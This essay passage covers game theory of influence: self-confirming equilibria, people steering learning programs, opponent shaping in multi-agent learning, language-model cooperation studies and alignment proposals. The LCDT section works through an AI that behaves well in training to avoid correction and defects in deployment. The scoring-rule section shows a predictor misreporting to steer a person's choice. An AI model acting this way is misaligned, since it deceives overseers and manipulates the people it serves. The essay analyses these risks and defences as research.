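Ruth also has to consider whether he will notice her defections. Suppose he detects each defection with probability *m* and defects forever after the first one he detects. Cooperating is worthwhile if *m* is at least (1 − *δ*)/*δ*. At a discount factor of 1/2 he must notice every time, but at 0.9 a chance of one in nine is enough. An influence too small to matter in a single exchange can therefore determine what she should do in a long relationship.

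Patience gives her a reason to cooperate only if Carl's policy responds to what she does. If he always defects, she should defect too, however much she cares about the future. Even when the game has no known end, it is still an equilibrium for both players to always defect, and in that equilibrium each is right to think that nothing they do will change what the other does.

### A mistake that play never reveals

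A player who wrongly believes that its actions have no influence on later rounds can go on believing it indefinitely. Suppose that every Monday for 20 weeks, Ruth can do her neighbour Carl a favour that lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 3. Every Thursday, he can do her a favour on the same terms. Carl returns every favour he receives but never does one first. Ruth believes he never does favours at all.

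She does nothing on Monday, and Carl does nothing on Thursday, as she predicted. After 20 weeks, her forecast has been right every time, and she has earned nothing. If she had done him a favour every week, she would have earned 40. Carl also expects no favours from her, so he loses nothing by following his rule and has no reason to change it.

Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, a term Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993. *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium* (Battigalli and Bordoli, 2022) defines it as a situation in which the players best respond to their beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what each player observes. The beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes, as Bonanno's player was about the computer that copied her. Kalai and Lehrer called a closely related idea a subjective equilibrium. The neighbours are not in a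 Nash equilibrium, because doing nothing isn't Ruth's best response to Carl's actual rule. But two neighbours whose actual rule was never to do favours would behave the same way, so an observer couldn't tell the two pairs apart.

Ruth could discover the mistake by doing Carl a single favour, and she would lose 1 if he didn't return it. She should try this in the first week if she thinks there is more than one chance in 41 that he returns favours. If she puts the chance at 2 per cent, she won't try, and she will have even less reason to try later, when fewer weeks remain. If she considers only the current week, she should try only if she puts the chance above one in three. Battigalli and Bordoli concentrate on such impatient players.

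Fudenberg and Levine (2009) explain in *Learning and Equilibrium* that learning can lead to such outcomes when players see only others' moves and not the policies behind them.

People can also overestimate their influence in this way. In one Nash equilibrium of the chain-store game, the chain is ready to fight every rival, and no rival ever enters. Each rival believes that opening a shop would start a price war. If the chain would actually share the market, no rival finds out, because none of them opens a shop.

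### Players too small to matter

An agent's conclusion that it has no influence on later rounds can be almost exactly true in a large enough population. Fudenberg and Levine describe a population whose members play a game with a new, anonymous partner each time. A player is unlikely to meet her current partner again for a long time, or even to meet anyone who has met someone who has met her, so it is not worth giving up anything now to influence how a partner plays in future.

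Suppose she draws a partner at random each round from a group of 100, and her discount factor *δ* is 0.9. If she defects against Carl, he will defect whenever they meet again. All later rounds together are worth nine present ones to her, but she meets him in only one round out of 100. Defecting therefore gains her 2 points now and loses her 0.18 later. Cooperating would be worthwhile only if *δ* were above 0.99. A more patient player needs a larger crowd before she can ignore her influence. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011) make the same qualification in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*.

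This calculation leaves out Carl's effect on other people. If Ruth's move changes how he plays, it may change how his next partner plays, and then that person's next partner. In *Learning from Personal Experience*, Ellison (1997) added one rational player to a large population whose members learn from their own encounters. This kind of learning can spread behaviour from person to person, so the rational player sometimes has a reason to consider later rounds. Whether one move can have this effect depends on the state of the population. If Carl's past experience leaves him almost undecided between two moves, one more encounter can change his choice, but if he has met 100 people who all did the same thing, a single exception will barely change what he expects.

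Anonymity matters as much as population size. If everyone hears that Ruth has defected and refuses to cooperate with her afterwards, a large population does not protect her from retaliation. She again needs a discount factor of only 1/2 for cooperation to be worthwhile.

### Steering an opponent that learns

In psychology and economics, "strategic teaching" means giving up something now to change what an opponent learns to do. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues studied it in *Rage Against the Machines* (2008) by having people play against computer programs. The experiment had 681 first-time players, most of them online, and many played again.

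Each player ran a firm that competed with a computer's firm for 40 rounds. The price was 109 minus the total number of units, and each unit cost 1 to make. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. If the player could commit to 54 units and the computer chose its most profitable response, the player would earn 1,458 and the computer 729. Players knew that they faced a fixed program but not how it worked.

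One program produced the best response to the player's previous output, plus a little random noise. It acted as if its own output had no influence on the player's later choices, which made it easy to lead. A player who kept making 54 units soon had the program making about 27. Internet players averaged 52 units against this program, which averaged 28.

One player did better still by repeating a cycle of four quantities. Without the noise, it works as follows.

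| Player's output | Program's output | Player's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

Flooding the market produced a loss, but it drove the program out in the next round. The player then made large profits while the program gradually returned. The cycle averages 1,520 a round, only 2 less than the best possible cycle. The player commented "tried to trick him" after one game and "tricked him" after another.

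Dürsch and colleagues also simulated an opponent for each program that could perfectly predict the program's next move, including the noise. This forecaster made the best response each round but ignored its own effect on later rounds. Against the program just described, the two would settle at about 36 units each. The forecaster would then earn roughly 1,296 a round, less than someone who always made 54 units. In the experiment, people who came back to play again earned more than the forecaster against three of the five programs. They could not predict the programs nearly as well, so they must have gained by influencing them.

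The forecaster did better against the other two programs. One, called fictitious play, responded to the average of all the player's past moves. People could lead it too, but they had to be patient, since each new move changed the average only slightly. The other program copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. If a player raised output to make it cut back, it raised its own output as well, and profits collapsed. The player had plenty of influence over this program, but couldn't use it to profit from raising output. Some people noticed, as 16 per cent of returning players began with low output against it, compared with only 1 per cent of first-time players.

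The returning players chose to come back, so they may have been keener or more skilled than average. The internet players also competed only for a place on a high-score table. Students who played for money in a laboratory were less aggressive, averaging 42 units compared with 49 on the internet, but 42 is still well above 36.

On average, these players earned more than the programs did, except against the one that imitated. They did so even though many of their choices earned considerably less in the current round than a best response would have. An observer who scored each move only by its immediate profit, assuming it had no effect on later rounds, would have advised the players against the choices that made them successful.

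People don't always use their influence well, even against a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against robots. Cognitive ability predicted how close participants came to the best policy, and other personal traits predicted a persistent tendency to cooperate.

People may also try to steer machines more than they steer one another. Dürsch and colleagues compare their results with a similar market experiment between people, in which firms produced about 9 per cent less than the Nash quantity. Against the programs, people produced about 33 per cent more than the Nash quantity. The experiments differed in length and in some details of the market, so the comparison is rough. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about being fair to other people, fear retaliation, or think that a person is harder to fool than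 a program.

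## AI systems that treat other agents as fixed

The computer program that always responded to its opponent's last output was easy to lead because its designers had written the no-influence assumption into it. An AI system can also pick up this assumption in training, or reach it by reasoning about the game. Some researchers have proposed building it into AI systems so that the systems have no incentive to deceive anyone.

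### Learning while others learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. The simplest way to train several programs together is to let each learn independently and treat the others as part of its environment. The usual methods assume that the environment stays the same, but here it changes as the other programs learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that independent learners often end up defecting against each other in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

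In the version of the dilemma they use, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose Ruth and Carl are programs that play many rounds of this game and start by moving at random. Neither responds to what the other does, so each earns 1 more per round by defecting, and both learn to defect. After that, neither can gain by changing alone.

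An independent learner accounts for how its moves affect later rounds of the same game, but not for how a change in its policy would affect what the other player learns from one game to the next.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called learning with opponent-learning awareness, which includes this effect. Let *θ*_R and *θ*_C be the numbers that define Ruth's and Carl's policies, and let *V*_R and *V*_C be their average payoffs. An independent Ruth adjusts *θ*_R to increase *V*_R(*θ*_R, *θ*_C). A learning-aware Ruth instead tries to increase

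*V*_R(*θ*_R, *θ*_C + *η* ∂*V*_C/∂*θ*_C)

The added term is Carl's next small learning step, of size *η*. That step depends on Ruth's policy, so she can choose a policy that teaches him to behave as she wants.

For example, suppose Ruth cooperates with probability *p* if Carl cooperated in the previous round, and never cooperates after he defects. Cooperating costs Carl 1 and brings him an average of 2*p* in the next round, so over a long game he learns to cooperate if *p* is above one half. If *p* is 0.6, he learns to cooperate every time, which earns him 0.2 a round and Ruth 1.4. Researchers call Ruth's strategy extortion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes how such methods can be used to get an opponent to cooperate, but also to exploit him.

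Weis and colleagues point out that Foerster's approach needs rigid assumptions about how the opponent learns, which become inconsistent if the opponent also accounts for other agents' learning. Later methods avoid modelling the opponent's learning explicitly by treating a long series of games as a single game. But they have to divide the programs into fast learners and slow learners that watch the fast ones.

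### Cooperation in a mixed pool

Weis and colleagues tested whether independent learners would cooperate if they met a wide enough variety of opponents. Each game lasted 100 rounds. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed opponents. Each fixed opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learners had to work out from the play what kind of opponent they faced.

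The researchers tried a standard learning method, which adjusts a policy directly, and a new one. The new method trains a model to predict the whole course of a game, including the program's own moves, and then simulates 15 rounds ahead to find the moves that lead to higher rewards. It is a practical version of the embedded agents that predict themselves. Programs trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other. These results are averages over ten runs with different random starting points.

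Weis and colleagues then repeated the training with one change at a time. When they removed the fixed opponents, the learning programs ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when they kept the mixed pool but gave each program information about its opponent at the start of a game. This was either a fixed opponent's five probabilities or a marker identifying the opponent as a learning program.

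It may seem odd that better information led to a worse result. Weis and colleagues explain it with a series of further experiments.

1. They trained a program only against fixed opponents. It learned to recognise an opponent's habits during a game and adapt to them.
2. They froze this program and trained a new one against it. The new program learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt. With the standard learning method, it earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. With the predictive method, it earned about 0.9, but still took the larger share.
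3. They took two programs that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both became more cooperative.

The third step makes sense if Ruth and Carl both use the extortionate policy with *p* = 0.6. Each act of cooperation then takes 1 point from the player who cooperates and returns 1.2, so both players have a reason to cooperate more often.

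In the mixed pool, the same program both adapts and extorts. Half its opponents follow fixed policies that it doesn't know in advance, so it has to adapt during the game, and this lets other learning programs influence it. A program that knows who it is facing doesn't need to adapt. It can use its best reply to a fixed opponent from the first round and learn a separate policy for other learners. Its training doesn't force that separate policy to respond to what a learner does. The learners therefore have no adaptation to exploit in each other, and they learn to defect, as they do without the fixed opponents.

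The leader in Bagwell's game loses her influence in a similar way, because the follower is so sure of her move that he ignores what he sees. In the mixed pool, uncertainty gives each program a reason to take the other's moves into account.

The programs in the mixed pool were still independent learners, and none calculated how its opponent would learn from one game to the next. But much of the opponent's adaptation now happened within a single game, where ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for how a program's moves affect later ones. The method still assumed that a program had no influence on its opponent's learning between games, but this assumption now ignored less of the opponent's adaptation.

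The experiment used small networks and only one game, so it doesn't show that large AI systems trained together would cooperate. Every match also lasted exactly 100 rounds, so perfectly rational players could reason backwards from the end and defect throughout. Weis and colleagues say that networks this small treat 100 rounds much like an endless game, but more capable ones might not. The standard method was also less stable than the predictive one. When two of its extorting programs met, they moved towards cooperation at first but sometimes fell back into defection.

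### Language models and strangers

Language models can reason about a game they have never been trained to play. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games with a similar conflict between individual and shared interests. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

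In single-round games, all the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time, and it contributed about 20 per cent of the time in a three-player game. Defecting is a reasonable choice for a player who cares only about its own points and knows nothing about the other player, so this result doesn't show that the models had misjudged their influence.

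The other conditions are more informative about that, because they gave the models ways to influence each other. The table shows average scores, where 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partners, who see a player's recent record | 0.32 |
| New partners, who also see the records of earlier partners | 0.23 |
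| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.70 |
| Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 |

The models cooperated far more when each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another with the same partner. Their written reasoning in these games often mentioned trust or influence over the other player. So the models that defected in single-round games could recognise influence when they had it.

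The models made less use of influence through reputation. When partners changed, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a player who had defected in the previous round, so cooperating brought better treatment than defecting. But they cooperated less with a player who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that models may find a contract easier to use because it states the new incentives openly, whereas they have to interpret a partner's history. The study tested only one or two versions of each arrangement, so other versions might produce a different ranking.

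Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Without any of these arrangements, the average score fell to 0.02. With repeated rounds, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. Competition between models can therefore increase cooperation if cooperating earns them more.

### Opponents that may think alike

A single round against a similar model raises the same problem as the copies' dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

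| Model | Behaviour as the reported similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its moves at every level, with cooperation rising slowly |

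Some models treat the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same move as them. The score above which they should cooperate depends on what they assume a dissimilar opponent would do. Let *b* be the score. If a dissimilar opponent always defects, cooperating is worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50 per cent. If a dissimilar opponent does the opposite, cooperating is still worth 2*b*, but defecting is worth *b* + 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*, so cooperating is better only above 75 per cent. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, but the first was more common.

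GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't control, even at 100 per cent similarity. Causal decision theorists reason this way, and the reasoning is correct about what the model can cause.

The cooperative models often trusted the similarity score too much, acting on a link between their choice and the opponent's without good evidence that there was one. In another version of the experiment, Kundu and colleagues told the models what the score was based on. Some scores supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how an opponent will play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. In the original version, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that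 a score existed but was unavailable.

The effect of real similarity scores also depended heavily on their source. Players averaged 1.02 points, barely more than from mutual defection, when the scores came from comparing answers to hard academic questions, on which the models often disagreed. They averaged 1.73 when the scores came from moral questions. When the models judged similarity themselves by reading an opponent's answers and reasoning, they tended to rate the opponent as highly similar, even on the academic questions.

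Similarity between models may also affect their behavior without the models reasoning about it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, and reports more cooperation between models with similar internal representations. But in one of its four games, a player has to guess a word from a one-word hint. Players may succeed at that game because they understand each other's hints, without either having considered whether their choices are linked.

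Cooperating on the basis of similarity is risky if the other side reasons differently. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies agents that influence each other without communication or any other causal action. In a comment on related experiments, Chan warns that a model that expects others to reason as it does may be exploited, and says there is some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested could be exploited in the same way. If DeepSeek and GPT 5.4 mini were both told they were 90 per cent similar, DeepSeek would cooperate and get nothing, while GPT 5.4 mini would defect and get 3. To do better, DeepSeek would have to predict how this opponent responds to the similarity score.

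### Training a model against its own copies

Training can also change how a model thinks about its copies. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on a prisoner's dilemma with another instance of itself, described in 32 ways. In one description, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or cut it. The payoffs were the same as in the mixed-pool experiment.

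For each description, the model produced 16 answers. The researchers graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 12 of the answers cooperate and 4 defect.

| | Number of answers | Grade | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 12 | 0.47 | −0.28 |
| Defect | 4 | 1.60 | +0.85 |

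The model therefore becomes more likely to defect, and the average grade falls from 1 when every answer cooperates to 0 when every answer defects. The grading compares each answer with the others as if the others were fixed, although they all come from the same model and change when it does. Bell and colleagues found the same problem in programs that compare acts while holding their own policy fixed.

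Before training, the model first concluded that slashing its price was better whatever the other stallholder did. It then reasoned that an identical model reading the same instructions would give the same answer, and it held its price.

After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. The researchers gave it 130 questions from a benchmark on attitudes to decision theory. Its answers to 24 of them changed from ones that only evidential decision theory supports to ones that only causal decision theory supports, while 2 changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

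The change depended partly on the question's wording, so training had not given Kimi a fixed view that it applied everywhere. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many users favour cooperating with a twin, recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training.

The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on exactly these dilemmas. They think that training several agents together in more ordinary tasks might have a similar but weaker effect, which developers might easily override. By contrast, when asked the same direct question, two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose functional decision theory in all 100 attempts. However, a model's stated preference for a theory may not predict how it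 plays, and the researchers didn't report how these two models would act against a copy.

### Making deception seem pointless

Some researchers want an AI system to treat people's choices as fixed because this could make it safer. They worry that a system whose goals conflict with its developers' might behave well during training to avoid being corrected, then pursue its own goals once it is in use. If it believed that its actions could not affect the developers' decisions, it would have no reason to pretend.

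*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes Lonely Causal Decision Theory as a way to make an agent treat other agents as fixed. An LCDT agent starts with a diagram of what causes what, as a causal decision theorist might. Before comparing its options, it finds every path from its current decision to another agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own, and cuts the last arrow in each path. It then fills in the decisions at the ends of those paths with a forecast that doesn't depend on what it chooses now.

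For example, in the smallest version of one of the proposal's test problems, an agent faces the same choice at two stages and can't tell which stage it is at.

- Training: agent's choice → overseer's decision → result. If the agent defects, it gets 1 and the run ends. If it cooperates, it gets nothing yet and moves on to deployment.
- Deployment: agent's choice → result. If the agent defects, it gets 4. If it cooperates, it gets 0.

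An agent that could tell training from deployment would cooperate in training and defect in deployment, which is the deception developers fear. An agent that can't tell them apart does best by randomising. If it defects with probability *p*, its average payoff is *p* + 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 5/8. The proposal gives the usual answer as one third, but that comes from an older puzzle with different payoffs. Such an agent would get through training with probability 3/8 and might then defect.

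An LCDT agent cuts the arrow from its training choice to the overseer's decision. If it is in training, it therefore expects the same payoff, *v*, whatever it does. Let *t* be the probability that it is in training. It calculates:

value of defecting = *tv* + 4(1 − *t*)

value of cooperating = *tv*

Defecting is better if there is any chance that the agent is in deployment, so it always defects, including in training, where the overseer sees the defection and the developers can correct the agent. The agent gets 1, less than the 1.56 it could have averaged by randomising. This is an intended result of its false belief. One defender of the proposal explained in the comments that LCDT is only supposed to ensure that an agent which would defect in deployment also defects in training, not to make the agent's goals good.

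The agent can still learn accurately how people respond to it, because it treats them as fixed only when it makes a decision. It can also make long-term plans whose success doesn't depend on influencing anyone.

### What an LCDT agent can't do

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it believes the request won't affect what the person does. The robot that froze in a crowd had a similar problem, but its designers were trying to fix it. An LCDT agent also can't learn to please a human judge in the usual way, because if its reward depends on the judge's decision, it expects every action to earn the same reward.

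The proposal's supporters therefore want to use LCDT mainly for imitation. The agent would predict what a trusted adviser would do and then do the same. This adviser would be imaginary, made up of simulated people who can consult further simulated people. The agent is rewarded for matching the adviser's answer, so it doesn't need to influence the adviser.

The method also depends on labelling people as agents. If the diagram represents a person as a collection of brain cells, none of which is an agent, the AI has no decision to disconnect. It could work out which words would make those cells produce behaviour that serves its goal, and deceive the person as effectively as any other system.

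Commenters raised further problems that arise even if the labels are right. In one commenter's example, Ruth, an LCDT agent, is about to burn a kite that Carl is flying. She expects him to move it left, move it right or gesture angrily, with equal probability. She can't let her own action change that forecast, so she must believe both that the kite will be gone and that there is a two-thirds chance he will still be flying it. A defender accepted that an LCDT agent's beliefs about the world become incoherent when it makes a decision, but thought this wouldn't matter for imitation.

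Another objection was that an agent can control the result of a person's choice without influencing the choice. Suppose Carl is about to press button A, and Ruth can swap the wires so that A does what B used to do. Her causal model leaves out any effect of her decision on Carl's, but it still includes the effect on the wiring. The critic accepted that Ruth would have no reason to hide the swap, so her overseers could often catch it in training. But if the developers kept correcting the tricks they noticed, they would be left with the ones they hadn't noticed. Another defender replied that what to do after catching bad behaviour is a more general problem, which LCDT isn't meant to solve.

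LCDT could also make an agent careless about harm. The agent ignores every effect that passes through other people's decisions, so it would accept a huge loss of that kind for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will act the same way regardless. One defender replied that developers would see such behaviour in training and correct it. The critic doubted that they could find an agent that consistently behaved well while ignoring so many consequences of its actions.

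Imitation may not avoid these problems either. To simulate an adviser accurately, the agent might have to create parts that are themselves agents. It would then believe that it couldn't influence those parts, so it might manage its own simulation badly. The defender agreed that this was a real concern.

### Predictors that gain nothing from their influence

Another approach lets an AI system know that it has influence but removes the reward for using it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers someone who asks an AI system to predict the result of each available action and then takes the action with the best predicted result. The developers reward the system for accuracy, but they can check only the prediction for the action taken. The system can therefore gain by steering the person towards an action whose result is easier to predict.

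Suppose Ruth wants a project to succeed. Plan A has a 50 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 25 per cent chance. Carl predicts each plan's chance of success, and his score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what actually happens, so a score closer to zero is better. If he is honest, Ruth chooses A and he averages −0.69. If he says that A has only a 20 per cent chance, she chooses B and he averages −0.56. Lying improves his score because B's result is less uncertain, and Ruth never finds out because she doesn't try A. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single predictor if the person always takes the action that looks best.

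Hudson's solution is to make two or more predictors compete. With two predictors, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Ruth judges each plan by the more favourable of the two predictions.

| Carl's report | Plan Ruth chooses | Carl's accuracy | Rival's accuracy | Carl's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Says A has a 20% chance | A | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
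| Says B has a 90% chance | B | −1.75 | −0.56 | −1.19 |

Carl knows he can still change Ruth's decision by exaggerating B's chances, but he loses by doing so. Even if he could get her to choose B without making a false prediction about it, his score would still be 0, because the easier plan would raise both predictors' accuracy equally.

Hudson proves that with this arrangement, the person takes the best action in every equilibrium, and the predictors are honest about that action. They may be wrong about actions the person doesn't take, but not by so much that a rival could profit. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all predictors alike, only this kind of competition gives the guarantee, and concludes that it is unlikely to arise by accident.

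In a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, predictors trained without competition learned to steer decisions. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving with these predictors but kept improving with competing ones. Competition could also remove manipulation that a predictor had already learned. Competition worked fastest when the two competing predictions came from slightly different versions of the same network.

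The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose Carl's rival knows nothing and gives every plan a 50 per cent chance, and Ruth averages the two predictions. If Carl is honest, A averages 50 per cent and B averages 37.5, so she chooses A and he scores 0. If he falsely says that A has a 20 per cent chance, its average drops to 35 per cent and she chooses B. He then scores 0.13, because B is easier than A for him to predict, but not for his rival. Hudson leaves differences in information for further work, although the simulated predictors stayed honest when their predictions differed slightly. The predictors must also be unable to do anything except predict, since one that could act might sabotage the project to make its forecast come true.

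Unlike LCDT, this approach doesn't require anyone to label agents in a diagram or give the system a false picture of the world. A predictor can still tell a person something useful and expect the person to act on it. But the approach covers only predictions, whereas LCDT was meant for agents that choose actions.

Whether competition gives exact copies an incentive to be honest also depends on how they reason. If their predictions always match, they are equally accurate and both score 0, whether or not they are honest. A copy that reasons as an evidential decision theorist would therefore see no advantage in honesty. A copy that treats the other's prediction as fixed would be honest, because it would expect to lose if it were less accurate. The training method in one of Hudson's experiments built in this assumption by holding a copy's prediction constant while adjusting the program. Treating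 a copy as fixed leads to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it gives the predictor a reason to be honest.
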